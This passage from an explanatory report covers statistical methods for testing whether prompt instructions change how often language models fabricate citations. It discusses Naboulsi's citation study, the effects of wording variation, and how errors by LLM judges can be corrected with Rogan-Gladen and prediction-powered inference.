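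The effect of asking for citations varied by subject too. Compared with the neutral prompt, the citation prompt raised the pooled rate by 36 points on legal questions, but by about 10 on academic and 11 on medical ones. Legal answers to the citation prompt also contained more citations, averaging 1.94 compared with about 1.25 in the other two subjects, which probably explains part of the difference.

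### One more base model

Naboulsi had planned to test 23 checkpoints but ran only 12. After noticing the shortfall, Naboulsi added three more from the original list: the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and the base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B. With these included, the size of one result changed a lot on one scale but only a little on another.

That result is the interaction, which measures how differently the post-trained and base models respond to the citation prompt. In percentage points, it is the change in the post-trained models minus the change in the base models. On the odds scale, it is the odds ratio for the post-trained models divided by the odds ratio for the base models. The table shows both, calculated from the average rates.

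| | Twelve checkpoints | Fifteen checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained models, neutral and citations | 34.2%, 73.7% | 35.2%, 74.9% |
| Base models, neutral and citations | 9.0%, 0.8% | 11.9%, 10.1% |
| Interaction in percentage points | 47.8 | 41.5 |
| Odds ratio, post-trained models | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Odds ratio, base models | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Interaction as a ratio of odds ratios | 69 | 6.6 |

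The post-trained models' figures barely changed, and almost all of the difference came from the base models, whose rate fell by about 2 percentage points instead of 8. A fall from 9.0% to 0.8% is small in percentage points, but it divides the odds by about 13. If the base models' rate had fallen to 0.1% instead, the ratio of odds ratios would have been over 500, while the interaction in percentage points would have risen only from 47.8 to about 48.5.

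The published ratios, 101.6 and 6.75, differ from those in the table because they come from a regression that allows for differences between questions and models, but they follow the same pattern. The post-trained models' rate still rose by about 40 points, although someone who saw only the published ratios might think that most of the effect had disappeared. The number of citations also explains part of the interaction. When Naboulsi adjusted for it, the ratio fell from 6.75 to 2.28.

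A single checkpoint caused the change in the base models. The raw rates show how it differed from the others.

| Base model | Neutral | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Results from the first three models suggest that base models fabricate less when asked for citations, but the Qwen model fabricated more, much like a post-trained model. Naboulsi does not know why, and no longer claims that the prompt lowers fabrication in base models generally. The first three models are also not fully independent evidence, because two are Llama 3.1 models of different sizes.

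The same caution applies to the post-trained models. The original nine come from only three series, two of which share a training recipe. When Naboulsi let the prompts' effects vary between models, the standard error of the interaction's log odds ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.75. The software also warned that three series were too few to estimate all the variation in that analysis.

The effect of the uncertainty prompt varied most, with a standard deviation between models of 1.2 on the log-odds scale in that analysis. The odds ratios for two models one standard deviation apart would therefore differ by a factor of about 3.4. This makes the average reduction a poor guide to what will happen in a particular model.

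A simple way to judge whether an effect transfers is to count the models in which the fabrication rate falls. If an instruction has no effect, each unrelated model is equally likely to show a rise or a fall, ignoring ties. The chance that all six models change in the same direction is then 2 × 0.5^6, or about 3%. For five models, it is about 6%. This calculation assumes the models are independent, so ten versions of one model can't be counted as ten models.

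Even when an instruction changes the fabrication rate in the same direction across models, the size of its effect on the next model is hard to predict. The medical caution described earlier lowered GPT-4o's rate by 30 points and GPT-5's by 57. Naboulsi's main results cover only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so they cannot show how current commercial chatbots would respond. The study is also a preprint by a single author, who was the only person to check the sample of labels.

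### Experiments that found little difference

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science. They asked each model for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references, with and without a combination of web search and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A program then searched for the titles. Of about 332,000 references, 50% were invalid, with rates ranging from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

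Neither the length of the list nor the combination of search and reasoning had a consistent effect across models. The researchers suggest that the cause is a basic limit in what the models know about publications, rather than the prompting strategy. But they did not test an instruction against inventing references, and every prompt required a fixed number of references, so the experiment cannot show whether allowing a shorter list would have helped.

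The effect wasn't consistent across models, but individual models could still have been affected, with some rates rising and others falling. The researchers switched web search and chain-of-thought prompting on together, so a benefit from one could have hidden harm from the other. Testing all four combinations would separate their effects.

The result also depends on whether a study counts references or responses. Xu and colleagues measured the share of references that were invalid. At DeepSeek's rate of 14%, and assuming independent references, about 78% of lists of 10 would contain an invalid reference, compared with 99% of lists of 30. Naboulsi counted responses, so asking for more citations could raise the measured rate even if each citation was as reliable as before.

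An incidental part of a prompt can cause fabrication. In one study, every reference Grok 4 gave in the area of artificial intelligence was invalid, and the model had pieced most of them together from the example papers in the prompt. An instruction that comes with worked examples could have a similar side effect, so a tester should compare it with a control that includes the same examples but not the instruction.

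An instruction can also change which works a model cites. The share of invalid references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. A prompt that asked for "careful, up-to-date sources" might therefore increase fabrication by leading the model to cite newer works, even if the word "careful" helped. Comparing the publication years of the references under each prompt would reveal a shift toward newer works.

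In their study of scientific authorship, Zhong and colleagues tried three wordings of the same task with DeepSeek-R1 on 1,004 papers. One was the original prompt, one emphasized care and accuracy in helping a researcher learn, and one told the model to act as an authoritative expert. The correlation between a paper's citation count and the model's error rate was −0.45 with the original wording and −0.47 with each of the others. Both differences were well within the range expected by chance.

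This result supports the researchers' conclusion that models make more errors on little-cited papers regardless of wording. It does not show that an appeal for care leaves the error rate unchanged, because the correlation they used depends only on how the papers rank. If a new wording halved the error rate on every paper, the correlation would stay the same. To measure the effect of the wording, a tester would compare the average error rates on the same papers under each wording. The prompts also gave the model no option to abstain, which removed the main way an appeal for care could have worked.

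### Several wordings of one instruction

Naboulsi used one wording for each type of prompt, so the results apply to a particular request for citations and a particular invitation to admit uncertainty. Moon's study of small models suggests that wording matters, since paraphrases of the same rule for abstaining produced very different abstention rates.

Two wordings can also have the same fabrication rate but fail on different questions. If one leads to fabrications on questions 1 to 40 out of 400 and the other on questions 41 to 80, both rates are 10%, but the outcome on 80 questions depends on the wording. A tester can find this by comparing the results question by question. Some differences will come from random sampling, so it helps to run one wording twice and count how many outcomes change.

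To make a claim about an instruction's meaning rather than a particular wording, a tester can sample wordings as well as questions. The tester collects several paraphrases before seeing any results, preferably from different people, checks that they all have the same meaning, and reports the results for all of them. Dropping the paraphrases that perform badly would repeat the problem of choosing the best of ten instructions.

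In an invented example, five paraphrases of "say so if you are not sure that a source exists" lower fabrication by 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 percentage points on the same 400 questions. Each reduction has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the questions and random draws. A tester who tried only the first paraphrase would report a reduction of 7 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 9.6. This is good evidence about that exact prompt, but the average reduction over all five is 3 points, which lies outside the interval.

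The five reductions have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.2/√5, or 1.4 points. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points, which includes zero, so the data do not establish that this type of instruction helps on average.

The result for a sixth paraphrase is even harder to predict, because that paraphrase may be unusually good or bad. The interval for a single new result extends 2.78 × 3.2 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 9.6 points, on either side of the average, from about −7 to 13 points. Someone who reads that "asking for honesty reduces fabrication by 3 points" and then writes their own version could see a large improvement or some harm.

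These intervals describe variation between wordings on one set of questions. If all the paraphrases share those questions and a single baseline run, an unusually high baseline rate makes every paraphrase look better. The intervals do not include that shared error. To cover new questions as well, the tester needs a variance with a term for each source of error. With W wordings, N questions, and one baseline response for each response with the instruction, the variance of the average reduction is approximately

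T/W + B/N + S/(W × N).

T is the variance of the true reduction between wordings and B, as before, is its variance between questions. S is again the sampling noise. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a better wording helps equally on every question. Adding questions reduces the last two terms but leaves the first unchanged.

The table compares four ways to allocate 2,000 pairs of responses. It uses the earlier values B = 0.010 and S = 0.0591, and assumes that the true reduction varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. In the last row, each question appears with only one wording, so both B and S are divided by 2,000.

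| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 2,000 questions | 3.1 points |
| 5 wordings, all on the same 400 questions | 1.5 |
| 20 wordings, all on the same 100 questions | 1.3 |
| 20 wordings, each on a different 100 questions | 0.9 |

The best way to test a general claim about an instruction is to spread many wordings of it across many questions. Assigning the wordings to questions at random avoids systematically giving any wording easier questions. With only 100 questions per wording, this design is poor at identifying the best wording.

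A company that will put one fixed prompt in its chatbot doesn't need to know how paraphrases would perform, so it can ignore T and test that prompt on all 2,000 questions. The standard error is then about 0.6 points. If the company later edits the prompt or switches to another model, it will need to test again.

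## When the judge makes mistakes

Every fabrication rate depends on a judge, which is the person, program or model that labels each response as fabricated or clean. Judges miss some fabrications and flag some clean responses, but the calculations so far have treated their labels as correct. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean responses that it labels as clean.

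### From the true rate to the observed rate

If R is the true fabrication rate, the judge flags

observed rate = R × sensitivity + (1 − R) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts fabrications the judge catches, and the second counts false alarms. In an invented example, an instruction lowers the true fabrication rate from 10% to 7%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

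| | Baseline | With the instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 7% | 3 points (30%) |
| Fabrications caught | 9% | 6.3% | |
| False alarms | 4.5% | 4.65% | |
| Observed rate | 13.5% | 10.95% | 2.55 points (19%) |

A third of the flags at baseline are false alarms, and the instruction does nothing to remove them. If the judge makes the same errors under both conditions, it shrinks any percentage-point reduction by the factor

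J = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Here J is 0.85, and 3 × 0.85 = 2.55. The relative reduction shrinks more, because false alarms also inflate the baseline. The effect is harder to detect too. With separate questions in each condition, 80% power takes about 2,590 questions per condition instead of 1,350.

A judge can also make a rate look too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel. In the example, that rate is one third. The observed rate is too high below that point, because false alarms outnumber missed fabrications, and too low above it.

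Solving the first equation for R gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for disease screening:

R = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The observed 13.5% becomes (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 10%, and 10.95% becomes 7%.

### When the instruction changes the judge's errors

Telling a model not to fabricate often changes the tone of its responses, and a judge may react to that tone. Arawjo notes that model judges tend to favor longer or more confident responses. Other judges might be lenient toward cautious responses.

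Suppose a model given an instruction writes "possibly 1931" instead of "1931" but invents the year just as often, and the tester counts both as fabrications. The true rate stays at 10%. If the hedged wording lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, the observed rate falls by 1 percentage point to 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the baseline sensitivity turns 12.5% into 8.8%, which increases the false reduction to 1.2 points.

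In general,

observed reduction = J × true reduction + R1 × (fall in sensitivity) + (1 − R1) × (rise in specificity),

where J is the baseline value and R1 is the true rate with the instruction. When R1 is 10%, a change in specificity matters nine times as much as an equal change in sensitivity. A rise in specificity from 0.95 to 0.96 is enough to create a false reduction of 0.9 points. An instruction that shortens responses could easily have this effect, since a shorter response gives the judge fewer claims to misread.

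These errors matter most when the true effect is small, because they do not shrink with it. A false reduction of 1 percentage point is minor next to the 30-point fall that Omar and colleagues measured in GPT-4o, but it would double the apparent size of a true 1-point reduction. Testing more questions makes a false reduction more likely to be statistically significant without correcting it. Suppose the prompt has no true effect, but the judge's errors create an apparent 1-point reduction and its verdicts differ between conditions on 7% of questions. A paired test with about 5,500 questions will then give a significant result about 80% of the time.

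High agreement with human labels offers little protection against misleading results. In the example, the judge agrees with a perfect human labeler on 94.5% of baseline responses and 93.5% of hedged ones, and few testers would worry about that difference. Arawjo found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The risk was lower for yes-or-no labels but did not disappear.

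Such an error could affect the comparison in Naser's (2026) *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, which asked ten models for references and looked for them in three publication databases. The hallucination rate was 74.1% when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work and 55.0% when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. GPT-4.1-mini then checked 225 of the verdicts by searching the web and found that 8 of the 75 references judged hallucinated were real. Naser chose the sample by verdict and did not report the errors for each prompt. If the databases are slower to list recent papers, false alarms could account for some of the 19-point gap. They are unlikely to account for all of it, but a gap of 2 or 3 points would be in doubt.

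### Testing the judge under both conditions

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of responses from each condition, without seeing the judge's verdict or the prompt, and then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each condition. Hedged wording in a response may still reveal the prompt, but mixing the responses in random order at least prevents labelers from working through one condition at a time as their standards gradually change.

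Estimating the judge's sensitivity takes many labels, because only true fabrications provide information about it. If 10% of responses are fabricated, a sample of 200 contains about 20 fabrications. If the judge catches 18 of them, its sensitivity could be from about 70% to 97%. To distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from 80% with 80% power, each condition needs about 200 fabrications, or 2,000 randomly chosen responses.

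A tester who labels mostly flagged responses finds more fabrications, but few of the ones the judge missed. In the example, only about one in 87 passed responses contains a fabrication. The tester can sample flagged and passed responses at different rates and weight the results to correct for the difference, but the estimate of sensitivity may then depend on two or three missed fabrications, each with a large weight.

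A simpler experiment tests the effect of tone alone. The tester collects 200 invented answers, for example about people who do not exist, and writes a flat and a hedged version of each. If the judge flags 180 of the flat versions and 160 of the hedged ones, the difference must come from the wording, because the invented content is the same. The tester can also extract the claim from each response and show the judge only that claim, such as "1931". This hides the tone, but the extraction can introduce errors.

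### How the citation study checked its labels

Naboulsi's study of invented citations under four prompts (see the previous section) reports its judging errors in unusual detail. A program first looked up 40,840 citations in publication and court databases and labeled 22% as real, 43% as fabricated and 35% as unverifiable. In a blind check of 50 citations from a pilot, the program's labels matched human labels only 46% of the time, mostly because it could not tell a nonexistent work from one the databases did not cover.

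A language model with web search therefore re-judged the 31,980 citations in the main experiment that the databases had not confirmed. Adding this step had raised agreement on the 50 pilot citations to 96%. But 88% of those citations were real, so labeling every citation real would have given 88% agreement, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Naboulsi later checked 150 citations from the main experiment, chosen to include more fabrications. The combined procedure caught 78% of the 73 fabrications. The model was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the databases and called a citation real, and in 48 of the 60 cases where it called a citation fabricated.

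The most serious problem was in a group of citations that the judge model had never examined. The registered procedure accepted every citation marked as real in the database check, but 8 of the 20 that Naboulsi checked from this group were fabricated. The corresponding error rate in the pilot had been 4.3%, so the error rate measured on one set of models did not hold for another.

These errors also depended on the prompt. A missed fabrication changes the outcome only if the procedure caught no other fabrication in the response. Among responses with citations, 26.4% were vulnerable in this way under the prompt that asked for citations, compared with 18.9% under the neutral prompt and 14.6% under the prompt that asked for a longer answer. Naboulsi had the model re-judge the 6,852 citations in the vulnerable responses that the database check had classified as real. The model classified 27% of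 them as fabricated, which changed 1,458 responses from clean to fabricated.

| Post-trained models | Neutral | Citations requested | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered procedure | 31.7% | 57.2% | 25.5 points |
| After re-judging | 34.2% | 73.7% | 39.5 points |

If the later labels are correct, the registered procedure detected about 93% of responses with a fabrication under the neutral prompt but only 78% under the citation prompt. This resembles the invented example with hedged wording, except that here the difference in sensitivity hid part of a real effect.

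The later labels contain errors too. Re-judging could only raise the fabrication rates, because Naboulsi applied it only to responses that had counted as clean. More of the re-judged citations came from the citation prompt, so that prompt had more chances for false alarms. If a fifth of the newly flagged responses under each prompt were false alarms, the rise in fabrication would be about 37 points instead of 39.5. The share of false alarms could be larger, since citations that a database has confirmed are more likely to be real. Both procedures support the conclusion that asking for citations sharply increases fabrication, but the 14-point gap between their estimates is larger than many of the effects that testers hope to measure.

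### A judge that changes during the test

The searching model also became less thorough partway through. Naboulsi divided its 31,980 judgments into three periods by how much checking the model reported.

| | First 16,500 | Next 7,500 | Last 7,980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments with no reported checking | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Citations called fabricated | 36.9% | 49.1% | 49.8% |

The mix of models, prompts and subjects hardly changed, so the citations probably did not become much worse. A lack of searching does not fully explain the change either, because the judge's reported effort recovered in the last period but its share of "fabricated" verdicts stayed high.

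Judging the two conditions in mixed order keeps this kind of drift from looking like an effect of the instruction. Naboulsi's prompts were evenly spread over the three periods, but the drift could still have affected some types of response more than others. A test of whether the drift differed by prompt was not significant (p = 0.12). Another test found that the relationship between the judge's checking effort and its verdicts varied by prompt, with nearly all of the difference coming from the prompt that invited the model to admit uncertainty. Naboulsi gives this result less weight because how much the judge searches depends partly on what it finds.

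Naboulsi also had the model judge 500 of the citations again. About one verdict in six changed, with no significant difference between prompts. But each prompt had only about 62 of these citations in each period. In the first period, 23.8% of verdicts changed under the citation prompt and 11.3% under the length prompt. The interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 26 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a large effect.

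Naboulsi labeled without seeing the judge's verdicts but worked alone, so there is no way to estimate how often the human labels were wrong. Any correction based on such labels adjusts the judge to match one person's decisions, including the mistakes.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A tester who has human labels for a random sample can use them to correct the judge's rate on a much larger sample. Suppose the judge labels 2,000 baseline responses, and people and the judge both label another 200. If those 200 match the example exactly, they contain 20 fabrications and 180 clean responses, and the judge flags 18 of the fabrications and 9 of the clean responses.

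The Rogan-Gladen correction uses these counts to estimate a sensitivity of 18/20 and a specificity of 171/180. Lee and colleagues give a variance for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty of both estimates:

[Q(1 − Q)/n + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + R² × Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J².

Q is the observed rate among the n machine-labeled responses, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. In the human-labeled sample, m1 is the number of fabrications and m0 is the number of clean responses. Adding machine labels reduces only the first term, and reducing the other two requires more human labels. A poor judge makes all three terms larger because they are divided by J².

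Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more simply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one. In the example, the judge flags 27 of the 200 labeled responses, but only 20 contain fabrications, so it overstates the rate by 3.5 points. Subtracting this from the observed 13.5% gives 10%. A refined version starts with the human rate in the labeled sample, then adds a fraction of the difference found by subtracting the judge's rate in the small sample from its rate in the large one. The best fraction here is about 0.6 because the judge is informative but imperfect.

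The table shows each method's standard error, calculated from the formulas of Lee and colleagues and those in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Estimate of the 10% baseline rate | Average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 responses | 3.5 points too high | 0.76 points |
| People alone, 200 responses | none | 2.12 |
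| Rogan-Gladen | almost none | 2.10 |
| Prediction-powered inference | none | 1.81 |
| Refined version | almost none | 1.49 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, 12.0% to 15.0%, but that interval excludes the true rate. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with 1,000 machine labels and 200 human ones. Ordinary intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

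The refined version is as precise as about 405 human labels would be without a judge. The gain in precision depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, which is 0.56 here. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if this value is at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo also sets a minimum of 15 human labels, which is far too few for measuring a small reduction in fabrication.

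To estimate the reduction, the tester repeats the procedure with another 2,000 machine-labeled and 200 human-labeled responses from the condition with the instruction. If the true rates are 10% and 7% and the conditions use separate questions, the refined version gives a corrected reduction that averages 3 points, with a standard error of 2.0 points. A typical interval runs from about −0.9 to 6.9 points. The judge's raw labels would typically give a reduction of 2.55 points with an interval from 0.5 to 4.6, which looks significant only because it ignores the judge's errors. Detecting the 3-point reduction with 80% power requires about 850 human labels per condition. Labeling responses to the same questions in both conditions would lower that number if the outcomes, or the judge's errors, are similar within each pair.

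The labeled responses must be a random sample, or the tester must know each response's chance of selection and weight the responses accordingly. Choosing responses because they look suspicious invalidates the usual confidence interval.

### When a correction makes the estimate worse

Correcting for a judge's errors can add so much noise that the judge is not worth using. In the table, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is hardly more precise than the estimate from the 200 human labels alone. If the judge's specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the corrected estimate's standard error would rise to about 2.9 points, and the tester would do better to use only the human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on users' preferences between chatbot responses. None of the judges made the corrected estimate more precise than the same number of human labels alone, though the stronger judges came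 closer. On another preference benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did improve precision.

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples when the human-labeled responses are a random subset. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains valid when the labeled sample and the responses under test have different fabrication rates, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both.

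| | True rate | Observed rate | Rogan-Gladen | Subtracting 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction works, judge's errors unchanged | 7% | 10.95% | 7.0% | 7.45% |
| Instruction does nothing, sensitivity falls to 0.80 | 10% | 12.5% | 8.8% | 9.0% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer in the first row, but both methods give a false reduction in the second. Detecting the change in sensitivity requires human labels from the condition with the instruction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or the type of prompt may affect a judge's errors. They suggest correcting groups such as short and long responses separately, which requires enough human labels in each group.

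Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example of a shared correction failing badly. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged whether the answers were correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
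|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Refined prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong result much worse, because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. Even prediction-powered inference, which got the direction right, produced an interval that excluded the true difference.

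Responses from one model under two prompts are probably more alike than responses from two different models, so a prompt test may be less vulnerable. But even with a good judge, a shared correction can mislead when the true difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The judge's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and that gap could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

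Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with an interval for the difference in J. A prompt tester can do the same for each condition. The judge can still bias the comparison when J is equal in both conditions, because a fall in sensitivity can offset a rise in specificity, and both changes make fabrication look rarer. For a test with 400 questions and two conditions, it may be simpler to have people label all 800 responses, so that the only labeling errors are human ones.
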